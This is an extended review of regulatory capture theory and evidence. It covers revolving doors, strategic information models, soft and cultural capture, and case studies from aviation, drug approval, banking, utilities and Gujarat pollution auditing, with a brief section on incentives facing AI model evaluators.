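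*Regulatory Capture: A Review* (Dal Bó, 2006) surveys the evidence on revolving doors and several other theories of influence, including coercive pressure on regulators. Later studies disagree about whether revolving doors lead to favours. The best evidence that they do comes from the US patent office. Tabakovic and Wollmann (cited in De Chiara and Schwarz) found that examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. The difference shrank when outside events, such as a recession, made those firms less likely to hire. Other inventors also cited the extra patents less often, which suggests that the examiners had lowered their standards.

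Emery and Faccio studied the careers of 1.9 million people in senior corporate positions, including former staff of more than 250 US agencies. They found no general sign that agencies had favoured the firms their staff later joined. Agencies that impose fines imposed unusually many around the time of the moves. Duchin and Wang (2024), in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, also associate revolving-door regulators with stricter enforcement.

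These averages could conceal favours, because many of the people in Emery and Faccio's data probably never had the power to help a firm. Emery and Faccio therefore looked separately at moves just after presidential elections, when senior officials often expect to lose their posts. Before those moves, the hiring firms had received unusually few fines and unusually many government contracts. This fits the theory that officials trade favours for jobs, though it doesn't prove that anybody made a deal. The study could also miss some favours because it leaves out junior jobs and jobs for relatives.

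Kempf's study of 245 credit analysts at the rating agency Moody's suggests how both theories could be right. According to Emery and Faccio, Kempf found that investment banks were more likely to hire accurate analysts than lenient ones, but an analyst who was lenient towards a particular bank had a better chance of a job there. Such a favour is valuable mainly to the firm that receives it, so studies that compare officials only by how strict they are overall would tend to miss it.

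### An evaluator that takes no fee

An AI evaluator that accepts no money from developers may still want access to their next models, and its staff may want jobs with those developers. The model of concealment partly fits such an evaluator. A developer could gain a lot if the evaluator kept quiet about a dangerous capability. The evidence may also be fairly hard, in that an evaluator can hide the record of a test, but the developer could expose a forged one by rerunning the test.

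Access may be a cheaper favour than any on Laffont and Tirole's list. They assume that favours cost the firm more than they are worth to the overseer, but early use of a model might cost a developer very little and be worth a great deal to an organisation that exists to test models. If each unit of benefit costs the developer 0.5, the formula gives a reward of 10/0.5, or 20, to offset a gain of 10. The reward actually needed can't exceed what the access is worth to the evaluator, but it could easily exceed the developer's whole gain.

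The legislature's remedies carry over less well to AI evaluation. No contract limits what a developer earns from an untested model, so no one can reduce the developer's gain from concealment by weakening its incentives. A private evaluator also usually has no one to reward it for reporting bad news. It has to rely on its reputation with funders and the public, who may never learn that it hid anything. Rules set in advance are easier to adopt, and an evaluator that has already committed to publishing its results has less opportunity to hide them in exchange for a benefit.

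The prospect of a job with a developer could make evaluators either more lenient or more rigorous. De Chiara and Schwarz expect unspoken bargains to last when firms are few, deal with their overseers repeatedly and hire in public, and frontier developers meet all three conditions. But a developer that wants good safety staff may prefer the evaluator who found its worst flaw. If AI evaluators behave like Kempf's analysts, any who show favouritism would report more leniently on the developer that later hires them than on its competitors.

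## Capture without payment: persuasion, borrowed analysis, overload and shared outlook

Officials who would never change a finding in exchange for a job can still decide as a firm would like. They may believe what it tells them, use its analysis because they lack the time to do their own, give in when it sends more material than they can review, or come to see the industry much as its managers do. None of this requires anyone to offer or accept anything, so rules against gifts would do little to prevent it.

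### Persuasion

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard economic model of advice from an interested expert. The expert knows something that a listener needs for a decision affecting them both. The expert can send any message and the listener can't check it, so the information is soft. Both know that the expert would prefer a somewhat different decision from the one the listener would.

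Suppose an agency must set a pollution limit between 0 (very strict) and 1 (very lax). The best limit for the public, m, depends on how hard the pollution is to remove, which only the firm knows. To the agency, every value of m is equally likely. If it sets a limit of y, the two sides' losses are

agency: (y − m)²

firm: (y − m − b)²

The agency therefore wants a limit of m, and the firm wants one that is laxer by b, its bias.

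With a bias b of 0.05, a firm that knew the best limit m was 0.40 would say 0.45 if the agency believed exact figures. The agency would expect this and subtract 0.05, so the firm would say 0.50, and so on. Exact figures therefore can't carry information, but the firm can still convey something by saying only which of several ranges m falls in. The agency responds with the middle of that range. The firm will be honest only if it is indifferent between the agency's two possible responses whenever m lies on the boundary between two ranges. This requires each range to be 4b, or 0.2, wider than the one below it.

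Three ranges with widths of w, w + 0.2 and w + 0.4 have to add up to 1, so w is about 0.133:

| The firm's message | Best limit lies between | Agency sets |
|---|---|---|
| "Strict" | 0 and 0.133 | 0.067 |
| "Medium" | 0.133 and 0.467 | 0.300 |
| "Lax" | 0.467 and 1 | 0.733 |

When m is 0.133, for example, the firm wants 0.183, which is halfway between the first two responses. Four ranges would not fit, because the last three alone would take up more than 1.2. With a bias of 0.25 or more, even two ranges would not fit, so the firm can't tell the agency anything.

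The firm is most precise when it admits, against its own interest, that a strict limit would be right. Its "lax" message covers more than half of the possibilities. Crawford and Sobel show that in every equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone, the speaker reveals only which range the truth falls in. They also show that the listener can expect to do better as the two sides' preferences become more similar. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected mistakes in the proof that these equilibria exist, and the theorem stands.

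In this model, the agency allows for the slant in the firm's messages, so the public gets less accurate decisions, but they don't lean towards the industry. The agency's limits are sometimes too lax and sometimes too strict, and they average 0.5, the same as the best limits. The firm would prefer to be able to prove the truth, because its loss would then be 0.0025 each time, compared with an average of about 0.018 when it can only send rough messages.

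Persuasion can lead to capture only if something else goes wrong. The agency might underestimate the firm's bias, or not realise that an apparently independent expert works for the firm. It might also suspect that a figure is too high but lack the evidence to defend a lower one in court.

Even then, the public may not be worse off. An agency that believed the firm would set nearly every limit 0.05 too lax, with an average loss of about 0.0025. The sceptical agency's average loss is 0.016, more than six times as much. Believing the firm is the better policy until the firm's bias reaches roughly 0.3. Beyond that, the agency would do better to ignore the firm and set a limit of 0.5. So an agency may have good reason to defer to a firm whose aims are close to the public's, even though every mistake will then favour the firm. But the agency has to know that the bias is small, and the firm is best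 placed to hide a large one. The model also has only one expert, and a rival's evidence could change the result.

### Borrowed analysis

Most overseers could do some research of their own, but it costs money and the firm's is free. Agrell and Gautier base their theory of soft capture on the temptation to rely on the firm's research. In their model, a legislature pays an overseer to study a firm's costs. The legislature can see whether a study exists but not how accurate it is.

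Suppose half of all firms have low costs and half have high costs. The overseer can spend 5 on a study that identifies a firm's costs correctly nine times in ten, or accept a free study from the firm that is right seven times in ten. The legislature pays the overseer 5 for either study, so the overseer breaks even if it does its own and keeps 5 if it forwards the firm's. Now suppose a low-cost firm earns a profit of 2 when the study identifies it correctly and 10 when the study mistakes it for a high-cost firm. Its expected profit is 2.8 with the overseer's study and 4.4 with the firm's. Both sides gain from using the firm's study, and neither has to promise the other anything. Pflüger (2020), in *Soft regulatory capture*, sees the absence of promises as an advantage over theories of side payments, which have to assume that the parties can enforce an illegal contract.

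In the pollution example, the firm lost when the agency was poorly informed. Here a low-cost firm gains from the legislature's ignorance, as in Laffont and Tirole's model. Knowing where the study came from helps the legislature interpret it but doesn't make it more accurate.

The firm provides its study only because the overseer might otherwise produce a better one. If the legislature no longer paid enough to cover a study, the firm would send nothing, since information about its costs can only reduce its profit. The more accurate the overseer's own study would be, the better the firm's free study has to be to satisfy the legislature. Agrell and Gautier therefore think that overseers need real expertise even if they rarely use it. But Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, gave the listener in Sobel and Crawford's model some information of its own and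 found that the expert might then reveal less. Whether a firm reveals more to a more expert overseer may depend on whether it is trying to prevent an investigation.

The legislature could instead pay for accuracy. The contract that the firm later accepts shows whether its costs were low, and therefore whether the study was right. But the overseer's study is right only 20 percentage points more often than the firm's, so the bonus for a correct study must be at least 5/0.2, or 25, to make the work worthwhile for the overseer. The legislature would pay 22.5 on average for a study that costs 5, and more if the firm was willing to bribe the overseer not to do it. Agrell and Gautier conclude that a legislature will tolerate soft capture when the firm's analysis is fairly good and the overseer's would be only slightly better.

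One of their examples is OSHA, the American workplace safety agency. Between 1971 and 2004 its staff fell from 2,300 to 2,100 while the number of workers it covered doubled. It relied heavily on "national consensus standards" that trade and professional associations had written. When it regulated vinyl chloride in 1974, it used an estimate from industry consultants that compliance would cost about $1 billion. The actual cost was between $228 million and $278 million. A congressional report in 1995 found similar overestimates for cotton dust, lead and formaldehyde. These are serious errors in the industry's favour, but OSHA issued the vinyl chloride rule anyway. The inflated estimate may have made the rule weaker, though that is harder to establish.

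European electricity regulators have borrowed whole rules from the industry. In 2001 Sweden's regulator, which oversaw 180 distributors, endorsed a voluntary scheme by their trade association for compensating customers after power cuts. Parliament later pressed it to write independent rules, and its proposal drew on the structure and amounts in the industry's scheme. The European Union gave a new agency responsibility for a common technical code for electricity grids. The grid operators' association started work in July 2009 and had taken over the drafting before the agency was due to open in March 2011. In both cases the industry influenced the rules, but Agrell and Gautier don't show that independent staff would have written better ones.

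In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argue that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by supplying research, political intelligence and labour. This help doesn't change the legislators' opinions, but work on the lobbyist's issue takes them less effort, so they do more of it.

The same reasoning could apply to an agency. Suppose it has 40 weeks of staff time and wants to write a rule on solvents that would take all 40. An industry then offers data and a draft for a different rule, on faster approvals, which reduces the work on that rule from 40 weeks to ten. The agency may write the approvals rule first. The industry hasn't persuaded the staff of anything, and the approvals rule may be a good one, but the solvents rule has to wait. A study of the approvals rule alone would miss this delay. Soft capture differs because the overseer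 replaces its own analysis with something less accurate.

Firms offer this kind of help. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) quotes a corporate official who spent about nine months leading work on a 300-page draft regulation, with technical data, and gave it to the EPA before the agency had started writing one. The official thought the draft had "a tremendous impact". An AI evaluator with a few weeks to test a model could be similarly tempted to build on the developer's test results.

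Nolan McCarty's *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (2014) deals with areas so complex that an agency struggles to develop its own expertise and has to learn from the industry. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, notes McCarty's finding that how much the agency can learn may depend on how close its preferences are to the firm's, which agrees with Sobel and Crawford's result. The legislature must then choose between a hostile agency, which may learn too little to regulate well, and a sympathetic one, which learns more but wants less regulation. Giving the agency more capacity would ease the problem, but in a complex field many of the people it could hire will have trained in the industry.

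### Overload

An agency that does its own analysis can still lose control of a decision if it has too much to read. Wagner uses the term "information capture" for the excessive use of information, and of the costs of handling it, to gain control over the rules an agency writes. The information may all be true, and its senders may not intend to overwhelm anyone.

American agencies usually have to invite comments on a proposed rule and consider everything they receive. Unlike court briefs, comments have no length limit. Because a company can use a neglected technical point to attack the rule in court, staff try to address every point, and they write long, defensive proposals in anticipation. One EPA rule drew 481 commenters. In a single week, the agency's staff spent 1,600 hours processing their comments, which is full-time work for 40 people.

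Long and technical proceedings also drive out the industry's opponents. A company cares about the few rules that affect its plants, while an environmental group has an interest in nearly everything the EPA does and usually has less money to spend. As the argument moves into detail, taking part becomes more expensive for the group and achieves less. It can't easily raise money by telling donors that it persuaded the EPA to require weekly instead of annual monitoring. Once such groups drop out, the agency hears mostly from the industry and expects the industry to bring most of the lawsuits. Wagner thinks that even officials determined to resist will then concede some points. Some may be relieved to let the industry write the rule, because that's the quickest way to get any binding limit on pollution.

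Wagner reports preliminary figures from a study of EPA rules on hazardous air pollutants. Before publishing a proposed rule, the agency recorded an average of 153 contacts with industry, nine with state and local regulators, and 0.7 with public interest groups. Industry also sent more than three quarters of the formal comments. Between the proposal and the final rule, the EPA made, on average, more than ten changes that weakened the rule and two that strengthened it. The number of comments was the best predictor of who got the changes they wanted.

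The published version, *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011), covers all of these rules, of which there are ninety according to a review in Jotwell. It argues that the imbalance affects the content of the rules. Wagner and colleagues also consider that the EPA may expect pressure from industry and start with an unusually strict proposal. If so, ten weakening changes might only bring the rule back to what the agency wanted.

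The figures are good evidence of unequal participation, but weaker evidence of overload. An agency that wants to know how a factory works will naturally talk to the people who run it, and 153 useful conversations are not an overload. To show overload, a researcher would need evidence that the agency would have decided differently if it had received the same facts more briefly.

Wagner doesn't expect overload to affect every rule. When a rule gets into the news, public interest groups have a reason to take part, and both sides try to make their case simple enough for politicians and voters. But fewer than 15% of the air pollutant rules got even one article across more than a hundred major newspapers.

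Some of what Wagner describes would not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which requires that the industry intended the result. A dozen companies that each send an honest and thorough comment could overwhelm an agency without meaning to. A private AI evaluator is less exposed to this problem because it has no legal duty to answer every submission, though a small team might still struggle with thousands of pages of internal records.

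### A shared outlook

Officials with plenty of time and good evidence still have to decide whom to trust. Kwak argues that an industry can influence these judgements through "cultural capture", which relies on shared assumptions that people rarely state. Engstrom (2013) contrasts such newer theories, in which an industry's ideas gradually come to dominate an agency's thinking, with the older account based on what each group has at stake.

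Kwak suggests three ways this could happen. Officials may favour people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, or people in their social circle. Psychologists and economists have found each effect outside regulation. In one experiment, people gave more money to members of their own group even when the groups were arbitrary. In another, people the experimenters had labelled "stars", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz, received better offers in a bargaining game. In a third study, supermarket cashiers worked harder when productive colleagues could see them, but only if they often shared shifts with those colleagues.

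Kwak thinks all three effects favoured banks before the financial crisis that began in 2007. Many regulators had worked in finance or could imagine doing so. Bankers were rich and admired, and famous economists supported their views. Banks also had the staff to keep visiting the agencies after the public had lost interest. In early 2011, the head of the US agency that regulates derivatives estimated that over 90% of its 475 meetings in the previous five months had been with large institutions and corporations.

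An official who favours a firm in the hope of a job would presumably switch sides for a better offer, but one who has absorbed the industry's outlook wouldn't, because they think they are serving the public. Kwak therefore expects cultural influence to be less reliable than bribery but longer lasting, and to matter more where the law makes bribery difficult.

This also makes it very hard to prove. In the 1990s a Californian sued Citibank over late fees on a credit card. During the case, the federal agency that supervised the bank proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, which meant that only the law of South Dakota, where the bank had put its card business, would apply. The Supreme Court deferred to the agency, and Citibank won. The agency may have identified with the bank, but it may also have believed that freeing banks from fifty sets of state rules would make credit cheaper,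 or have thought that the law treated late fees as interest.

Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, recalls that the hard part was separating cultural capture from ordinary ideology. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, accepts that regulatory decisions always have more than enough causes to explain them. American voters had elected presidents who wanted less regulation, and those presidents appointed officials who agreed. People have also always cared about status and friendship, so these can't by themselves explain why financial regulation loosened when it did. Kwak replies that the influence of status and friendship probably grew as finance became more complex and bankers' pay rose further above officials'. That's plausible, but other explanations fit the same period.

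Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I just cannot get you out of my head*, tried to measure a shared outlook directly. They surveyed staff at the two Dutch agencies that supervise banks and other financial firms, asking, for example, whether criticism of the financial sector felt like a personal insult. Staff who had worked longer in the sector identified with it more. Those who identified with it more reported doing their jobs less well, unless they also identified strongly with being a supervisor.

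The survey gives only modest support to the theory. The correlation between years in the sector and identification with it was 0.17, so years in the sector account for about 3% of the variation in identification. Because the survey was anonymous, Veltrop and de Haan had to ask people how their boss would rate them. The questions were about whether they completed their duties, so the answers don't show that anybody was lenient towards a bank. It's also possible that people who are unhappy as supervisors come to identify with their old industry.

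Actual decisions would be better evidence. Veltrop and de Haan cite a study by Cohen, which found that between 1955 and 1974, members of the US communications regulator who had worked in the industry supported its interests more often than other members did. But presidents may have chosen them because they already favored the industry.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

In all four cases, an outsider may see an honest agency whose decisions tend to suit the industry. The best way to find the cause is to change one part of the agency's situation and see whether its decisions change.

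| Possible cause | Change to make | Expected result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Show officials how wrong the firm's past estimates were | They start to correct for the slant |
| Borrowed analysis | Reward officials for accurate studies | They do more of their own, and disagree with the firm more often |
| Overload | Limit the length of submissions, or pay for opponents to take part | Decisions change although the firm's arguments have not |
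| Shared outlook | Have somebody outside the officials' circle present the same evidence | They find it less convincing |

A budget increase would help distinguish between two reasons agencies borrow industry's analysis. An agency that uses industry's drafts because it is short of staff should use fewer of them when its budget rises. In Agrell and Gautier's model, the overseer already has the money for a study, so a larger budget would change nothing unless it depended on accuracy.

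Banning officials from taking jobs in the industry could help distinguish those who share a firm's outlook from those who hope for a reward. Officials who wanted jobs would have less reason to favour the firm, while those who sincerely shared its views would continue to favour it.

Reforms rarely change only one thing, and the mechanisms can reinforce each other. Kwak expects officials to rely more on status and friendship when they can't work through the evidence, so limiting submissions might weaken the effects of a shared outlook as well as overload. Other reforms could weaken one mechanism but strengthen another. About half of Dutch financial supervisors come from the industry, partly because their agencies need people who understand its products. Hiring more people from the industry would help an agency do its own analysis, but might also bring in more people who see the industry's concerns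 as their own.

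## Evidence from aviation, drugs, banking, utilities and pollution auditing

Disaster investigators can establish what a firm told its regulator, but not what would have happened if the regulator had known more. Researchers who compare thousands of decisions struggle to isolate the effect of information, because regulators who know more usually differ from their colleagues in other ways too. Economists avoided both problems in the Indian state of Gujarat by changing the incentives of pollution auditors at randomly chosen factories. The evidence from aviation, drugs, banking and electricity shows less about causes, but it comes from regulators whose work is much harder to check.

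### Aviation: the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward, which changed how the plane handled. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS repeatedly. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

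Boeing held nearly all the data on MCAS. The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017 as the 12th derivative of the original 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). When a manufacturer modifies an approved design, the FAA mostly reviews the changes, and it relies on the manufacturer to explain which ones matter. Boeing employees acting as FAA designees also did much of the reviewing.

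The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but many of its staff did not know how powerful it was. Boeing first designed it to move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so that it could also work at low speeds. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight test staff knew of the change, but important certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not. Boeing had not sent the agency certification documents describing the change.

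Boeing also had a test result that the FAA never saw. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the final report of an 18-month investigation by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, criticises Boeing for withholding this result. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about it and didn't pass it on. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the FAA's representatives at Boeing said they had perceived undue pressure.

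In a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training. The group left MCAS out of its report, so U.S. airlines' manuals and training materials left it out too. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

These facts are good evidence that Boeing hid information and that the FAA relied too heavily on Boeing's analysis. A panel of American and foreign aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The House investigators described FAA managers overruling their own specialists at Boeing's request. In one case, the specialists wanted the MAX's rudder cables better protected against an engine breaking apart. Such overruling is closer to the usual idea of capture, but it did not cause the crashes.

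Ordinary error also played a large part. According to Business Jet Traveler, the House investigators blamed pressure to get the plane into production and faulty assumptions about how quickly pilots would react. Many of Boeing's engineers may have believed those assumptions. The FAA also failed to share information internally, which is a failure of management. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, but the inspector general and the international panel had also found that important FAA staff were poorly informed.

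It is hard to say how much delegation itself contributed. Government engineers might have demanded a safer design if they had seen the ten-second result, but without it they might have made the same assumption about pilots as Boeing did. Taking work back from a manufacturer's employees does little good if the manufacturer can still hide its test results.

After the crashes, the FAA withdrew Boeing's delegated power to issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX planes. It did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. Airways distinguishes these certificates, which cover individual aircraft, from approval of the design. The flaw in MCAS was part of the design the FAA had approved, so an FAA inspector checking each plane at the factory would not have caught it. The law Congress passed in 2020 did more about design. It requires manufacturers to disclose more, requires the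 FAA to approve the people who represent it inside a company, and lets the FAA penalise managers who interfere with them.

The FAA has since returned to Boeing, in stages, the power to issue airworthiness certificates. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's general authorisation for three years, and from September Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for the two models in alternate weeks. In July 2026 the FAA let Boeing issue all of them again. AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* reports that an eight-month review found that the company and the agency's inspectors produced comparable results. Alternating the work was a sensible way to compare them, but Boeing knew the FAA was watching and had good reason to be careful. The FAA says its inspectors can now spend more time looking for problems earlier in production.

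### Drugs: fees and deadlines at the FDA

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States runs the trials and gives the results to the FDA. Since 1992 it has also paid a fee towards the cost of the review. In return, the FDA agreed to decide most applications by a deadline. In 1997 Congress shortened the target for standard reviews to ten months and kept the target for priority drugs at six. Critics said the law made the FDA too dependent on drug companies for money, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008).

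The average FDA drug review took 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Patients benefit when a good drug arrives 14 months sooner, so faster reviews alone are not a sign of capture.

*Drug-review deadlines and safety problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, examined how the deadlines affected the safety of new drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. After the FDA adopted deadlines, it made a much larger share of its approvals in the weeks just before they expired. About 14% of drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of drugs approved at other times. These problems included withdrawal from the market and a "black box" warning, the most serious kind that the FDA puts on a label. According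 to *News Briefs*, the drugs approved at the deadline included the painkiller Vioxx and the diabetes drug Rezulin, both of which companies later withdrew.

The FDA disputed the findings, and Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the agency was preparing a rebuttal. The dispute was partly about missing data. Carpenter admitted in a memo that the study had left out four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA had missed many too. In the revised analysis, 5% of the 226 drugs approved at other times had safety problems, up from 3%. Drugs approved near the deadline still had a higher rate, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

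The correction matters because five per cent of 226 is only about 11 drugs, so a few missing warnings could change the result considerably. The original estimate of a nearly fivefold difference was probably too precise for data like these.

Another possible explanation is that reviewers may approve easy drugs quickly and take until the deadline over doubtful ones. Approvals just before the deadline would then turn out worse even if nobody had rushed. But doubtful drugs should also be common among drugs approved after the deadline, and those had fewer safety problems than the ones approved just before it. This makes the difficulty of the drugs a less convincing explanation but doesn't rule it out, since reviewers might, for instance, miss a deadline because they have asked for more safety data.

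If deadlines did cause the problems, the mechanism is closest to overload, because reviewers had the companies' evidence but not enough time to work through it. Nothing in the study suggests that they wanted to please the industry. The study also did not separate the effect of the fees from that of the deadlines, which were introduced together. A government could impose the same deadlines on an agency funded entirely by taxes. According to Psychiatric Times, Carpenter and colleagues argued that hiring more staff would speed up reviews without the added risk. The industry did bargain for the deadlines, so anyone alleging capture would have some evidence of influence, but they would still have to show that the harm from unsafe drugs outweighed the benefit of getting good ones sooner.

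### Banking: supervisors at the New York Fed

Bank supervisors depend on the same banks year after year for information about loans, trades and plans. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, to study what had gone wrong. Beim (2014) recalled in Senate testimony that the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, had commissioned the work as a project on systemic risk, the danger that trouble at some banks will bring down the financial system.

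Beim reported that the New York Fed's culture was too risk-averse to respond quickly to new problems. Several people there thought supervisors had deferred too much to banks, and so had been less forceful in finding problems and following them up. One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), Beim later said that senior officers had asked him to remove the quotation but gave no argument for doing so, and he refused.

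This evidence is useful because it comes from people inside the agency, who had little to gain by criticising it. It fits Kwak's idea of cultural capture better than it fits a trade of favours, which a new employee would hardly have had time to arrange. But the staff gave these opinions after a disaster, when everybody was looking for mistakes, and one supervisor's remark can't show how common the problem was. The risk aversion Beim described could also explain much of the deference, because staff who are afraid to contradict their managers will raise fewer problems about banks, even if they have no sympathy for bankers.

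A larger study, *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014), looked for signs that supervisors were going easy on banks in the hope of a job. It collected the career histories of about 34,000 current and former employees of American banking regulators from a professional networking website. It measured how strict each regulator was in each state and year by counting severe actions, such as orders to stop a dangerous practice or the withdrawal of deposit insurance.

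Lucca and colleagues found that more bank supervisors left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, and even more people joined the regulators. They reasoned that if supervisors were trading leniency for jobs, fewer would move to banks when enforcement was strict. The pattern remained in comparisons of states in the same year, so the national business cycle can't explain it. Lucca and colleagues thought it fitted a "schooling" theory, in which officials learn complicated rules and then sell that knowledge to banks. On this theory the danger is excessive complexity, because officials who expect to leave have a reason to favour rules that only they understand.

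The result counts against a widespread trade of leniency for jobs, but Lucca and colleagues call their test somewhat naïve. They had only totals for each regulator and no record of how each examiner had treated the bank that later hired them. A few valuable favours could easily go unnoticed in such totals, as they could in Emery and Faccio's averages. Banks in trouble also attract more enforcement and may need to hire people who know how to satisfy the regulator, which would produce the same pattern even if no one had favoured complex rules. People who post their CVs online may also be more interested in changing jobs than those who don't.

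The same data show that regulators have trouble keeping staff. About 88% of those who started in 1988 stayed in regulation for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. Highly educated staff tended to leave sooner. This turnover could make regulators more dependent on banks' own analysis, even if nobody who left had ever favoured a bank.

### Utilities: do better-informed regulators decide differently?

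Most American states have a commission that sets the rates private electricity companies may charge. If a company's costs rise, it applies for higher rates and submits plenty of evidence. If its costs fall, it has no reason to tell anyone, so the commission has to discover the excess profit and prove it.

Fremeth and Holburn (2009), in *Information Asymmetries and Regulatory Rate-Making*, contrast two cases. In 2005, after spending heavily on its network, Commonwealth Edison asked the Illinois commission for another $345 million a year. It filed more than 600 pages of evidence on over 100 cost issues, and after nearly a year the commission granted part of the increase. In the other case, Duke Energy understated its regulated income in the Carolinas by $124 million between 1998 and 2000, partly by charging costs from its unregulated business to the regulated one. South Carolina's commission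 did not notice for almost three years, until an analyst in Duke's accounting department reported it.

Duke settled and agreed to keep more transparent accounts. In 2003 the commission's staff saw from the new accounts that Duke was earning a 14.25% return on its shareholders' investment, above the 12.25% target. Duke accepted a rate cut of $30 million a year, partly to avoid a full investigation. The commission had much the same powers as before, but better information about Duke's finances.

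*Information Asymmetries and Regulatory Decision Costs* (Fremeth and Holburn, 2010) covers a wider sample of 190 electricity companies in 48 states from 1980 to 2000. Commissions raised rates 947 times and cut them 218 times. In an average year, a company had a 24% chance of an increase and a 5% chance of a cut. Fremeth and Holburn couldn't observe what commissioners knew, so they used experience and staff numbers as proxies. They estimated how these affected the chance of each decision, controlling for interest rates, fuel costs, investment and fixed differences between states and companies.

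| Difference between commissions | Chance of an increase | Chance of a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioners have served about 2.8 years longer | Down 2.3 percentage points | Up 1.9 points |
| More staff for the state's population (one standard deviation) | No clear effect | Up 1.2 points |
| The state has an office to represent consumers | Down 10.2 points | No clear effect |

The effects of experience are small in absolute terms, but a rise of 1.9 points is large when rate cuts happen only about 5% of the time. Fremeth and Holburn used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. On the stricter two-sided test, the link between experience and rate cuts would still be significant at the usual 5% level, but the links between experience and rate increases, and between staff numbers and rate cuts, would narrowly miss it.

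Consumer offices appear to block increases, but Fremeth and Holburn found no clear sign that they bring about cuts. This result fits the theory of dependence especially well. A company that asks for more money has to disclose its accounts, which gives its opponents evidence to use against it. They have little such evidence when a company is earning too much and hasn't asked for an increase.

Experienced commissioners may have been tougher for other reasons. Fremeth and Holburn consider whether organised consumers gradually capture them, which would also lead to lower rates. Low rates may also cause long service, since commissioners who keep rates down may be more popular and so keep their jobs for longer. And lower rates aren't always better for the public, since a company that can't cover its costs may neglect its network. Still, the study is hard to reconcile with the simple claim that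 officials grow closer to the industry the longer they work with it.

### Pollution auditing: the Gujarat trial

Gujarat has some of the most polluted industrial areas in India. Since 1996 it has required factories that could cause serious pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chose and paid its auditor, as companies do with their financial auditors.

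The rules required auditors to have technical qualifications and get a new certificate every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator disqualify anyone who filed a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would usually have cost about 40,000 to do properly, and many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely read them.

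Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants that had to submit audits of this kind in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They assigned 233 plants at random to the new system for 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

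- **Random assignment.** The researchers chose each plant's auditor by lottery, and the plant couldn't replace them.
- **Pooled pay.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover a proper audit and leave a small profit.
- **Back-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges returned without warning to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
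- **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The accuracy payments kept the average fee at 45,000 rupees. An auditor who moved from the bottom group to the top would earn 17,500 more per audit. For each pollutant, Duflo and colleagues calculated

error = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / s

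where s is the standard deviation of the back-check readings, a measure of how widely they vary. They averaged the errors for water pollutants and for air pollutants, then took the average of the two. Because the errors kept their signs, an auditor who reported one pollutant too high and another too low could in principle still have scored well.

To measure the effect of the new system, the researchers also sent the engineering colleges to some of the plants under the old one. They did not warn those plants' auditors or use the results to set anyone's pay.

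#### How auditors behaved

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles such as soot and dust. Nearly three quarters of the readings they reported were between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checks found 59% of plants above the limit and only 19% in that range. Auditors seem to have chosen readings that were under the limit but not suspiciously low.

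Duflo and colleagues considered two more innocent explanations. Plants might have controlled their pollution just enough to comply, or the industry might have persuaded the government to set limits that most plants could just meet. In either case, the true readings would also have clustered below the limit, but they didn't.

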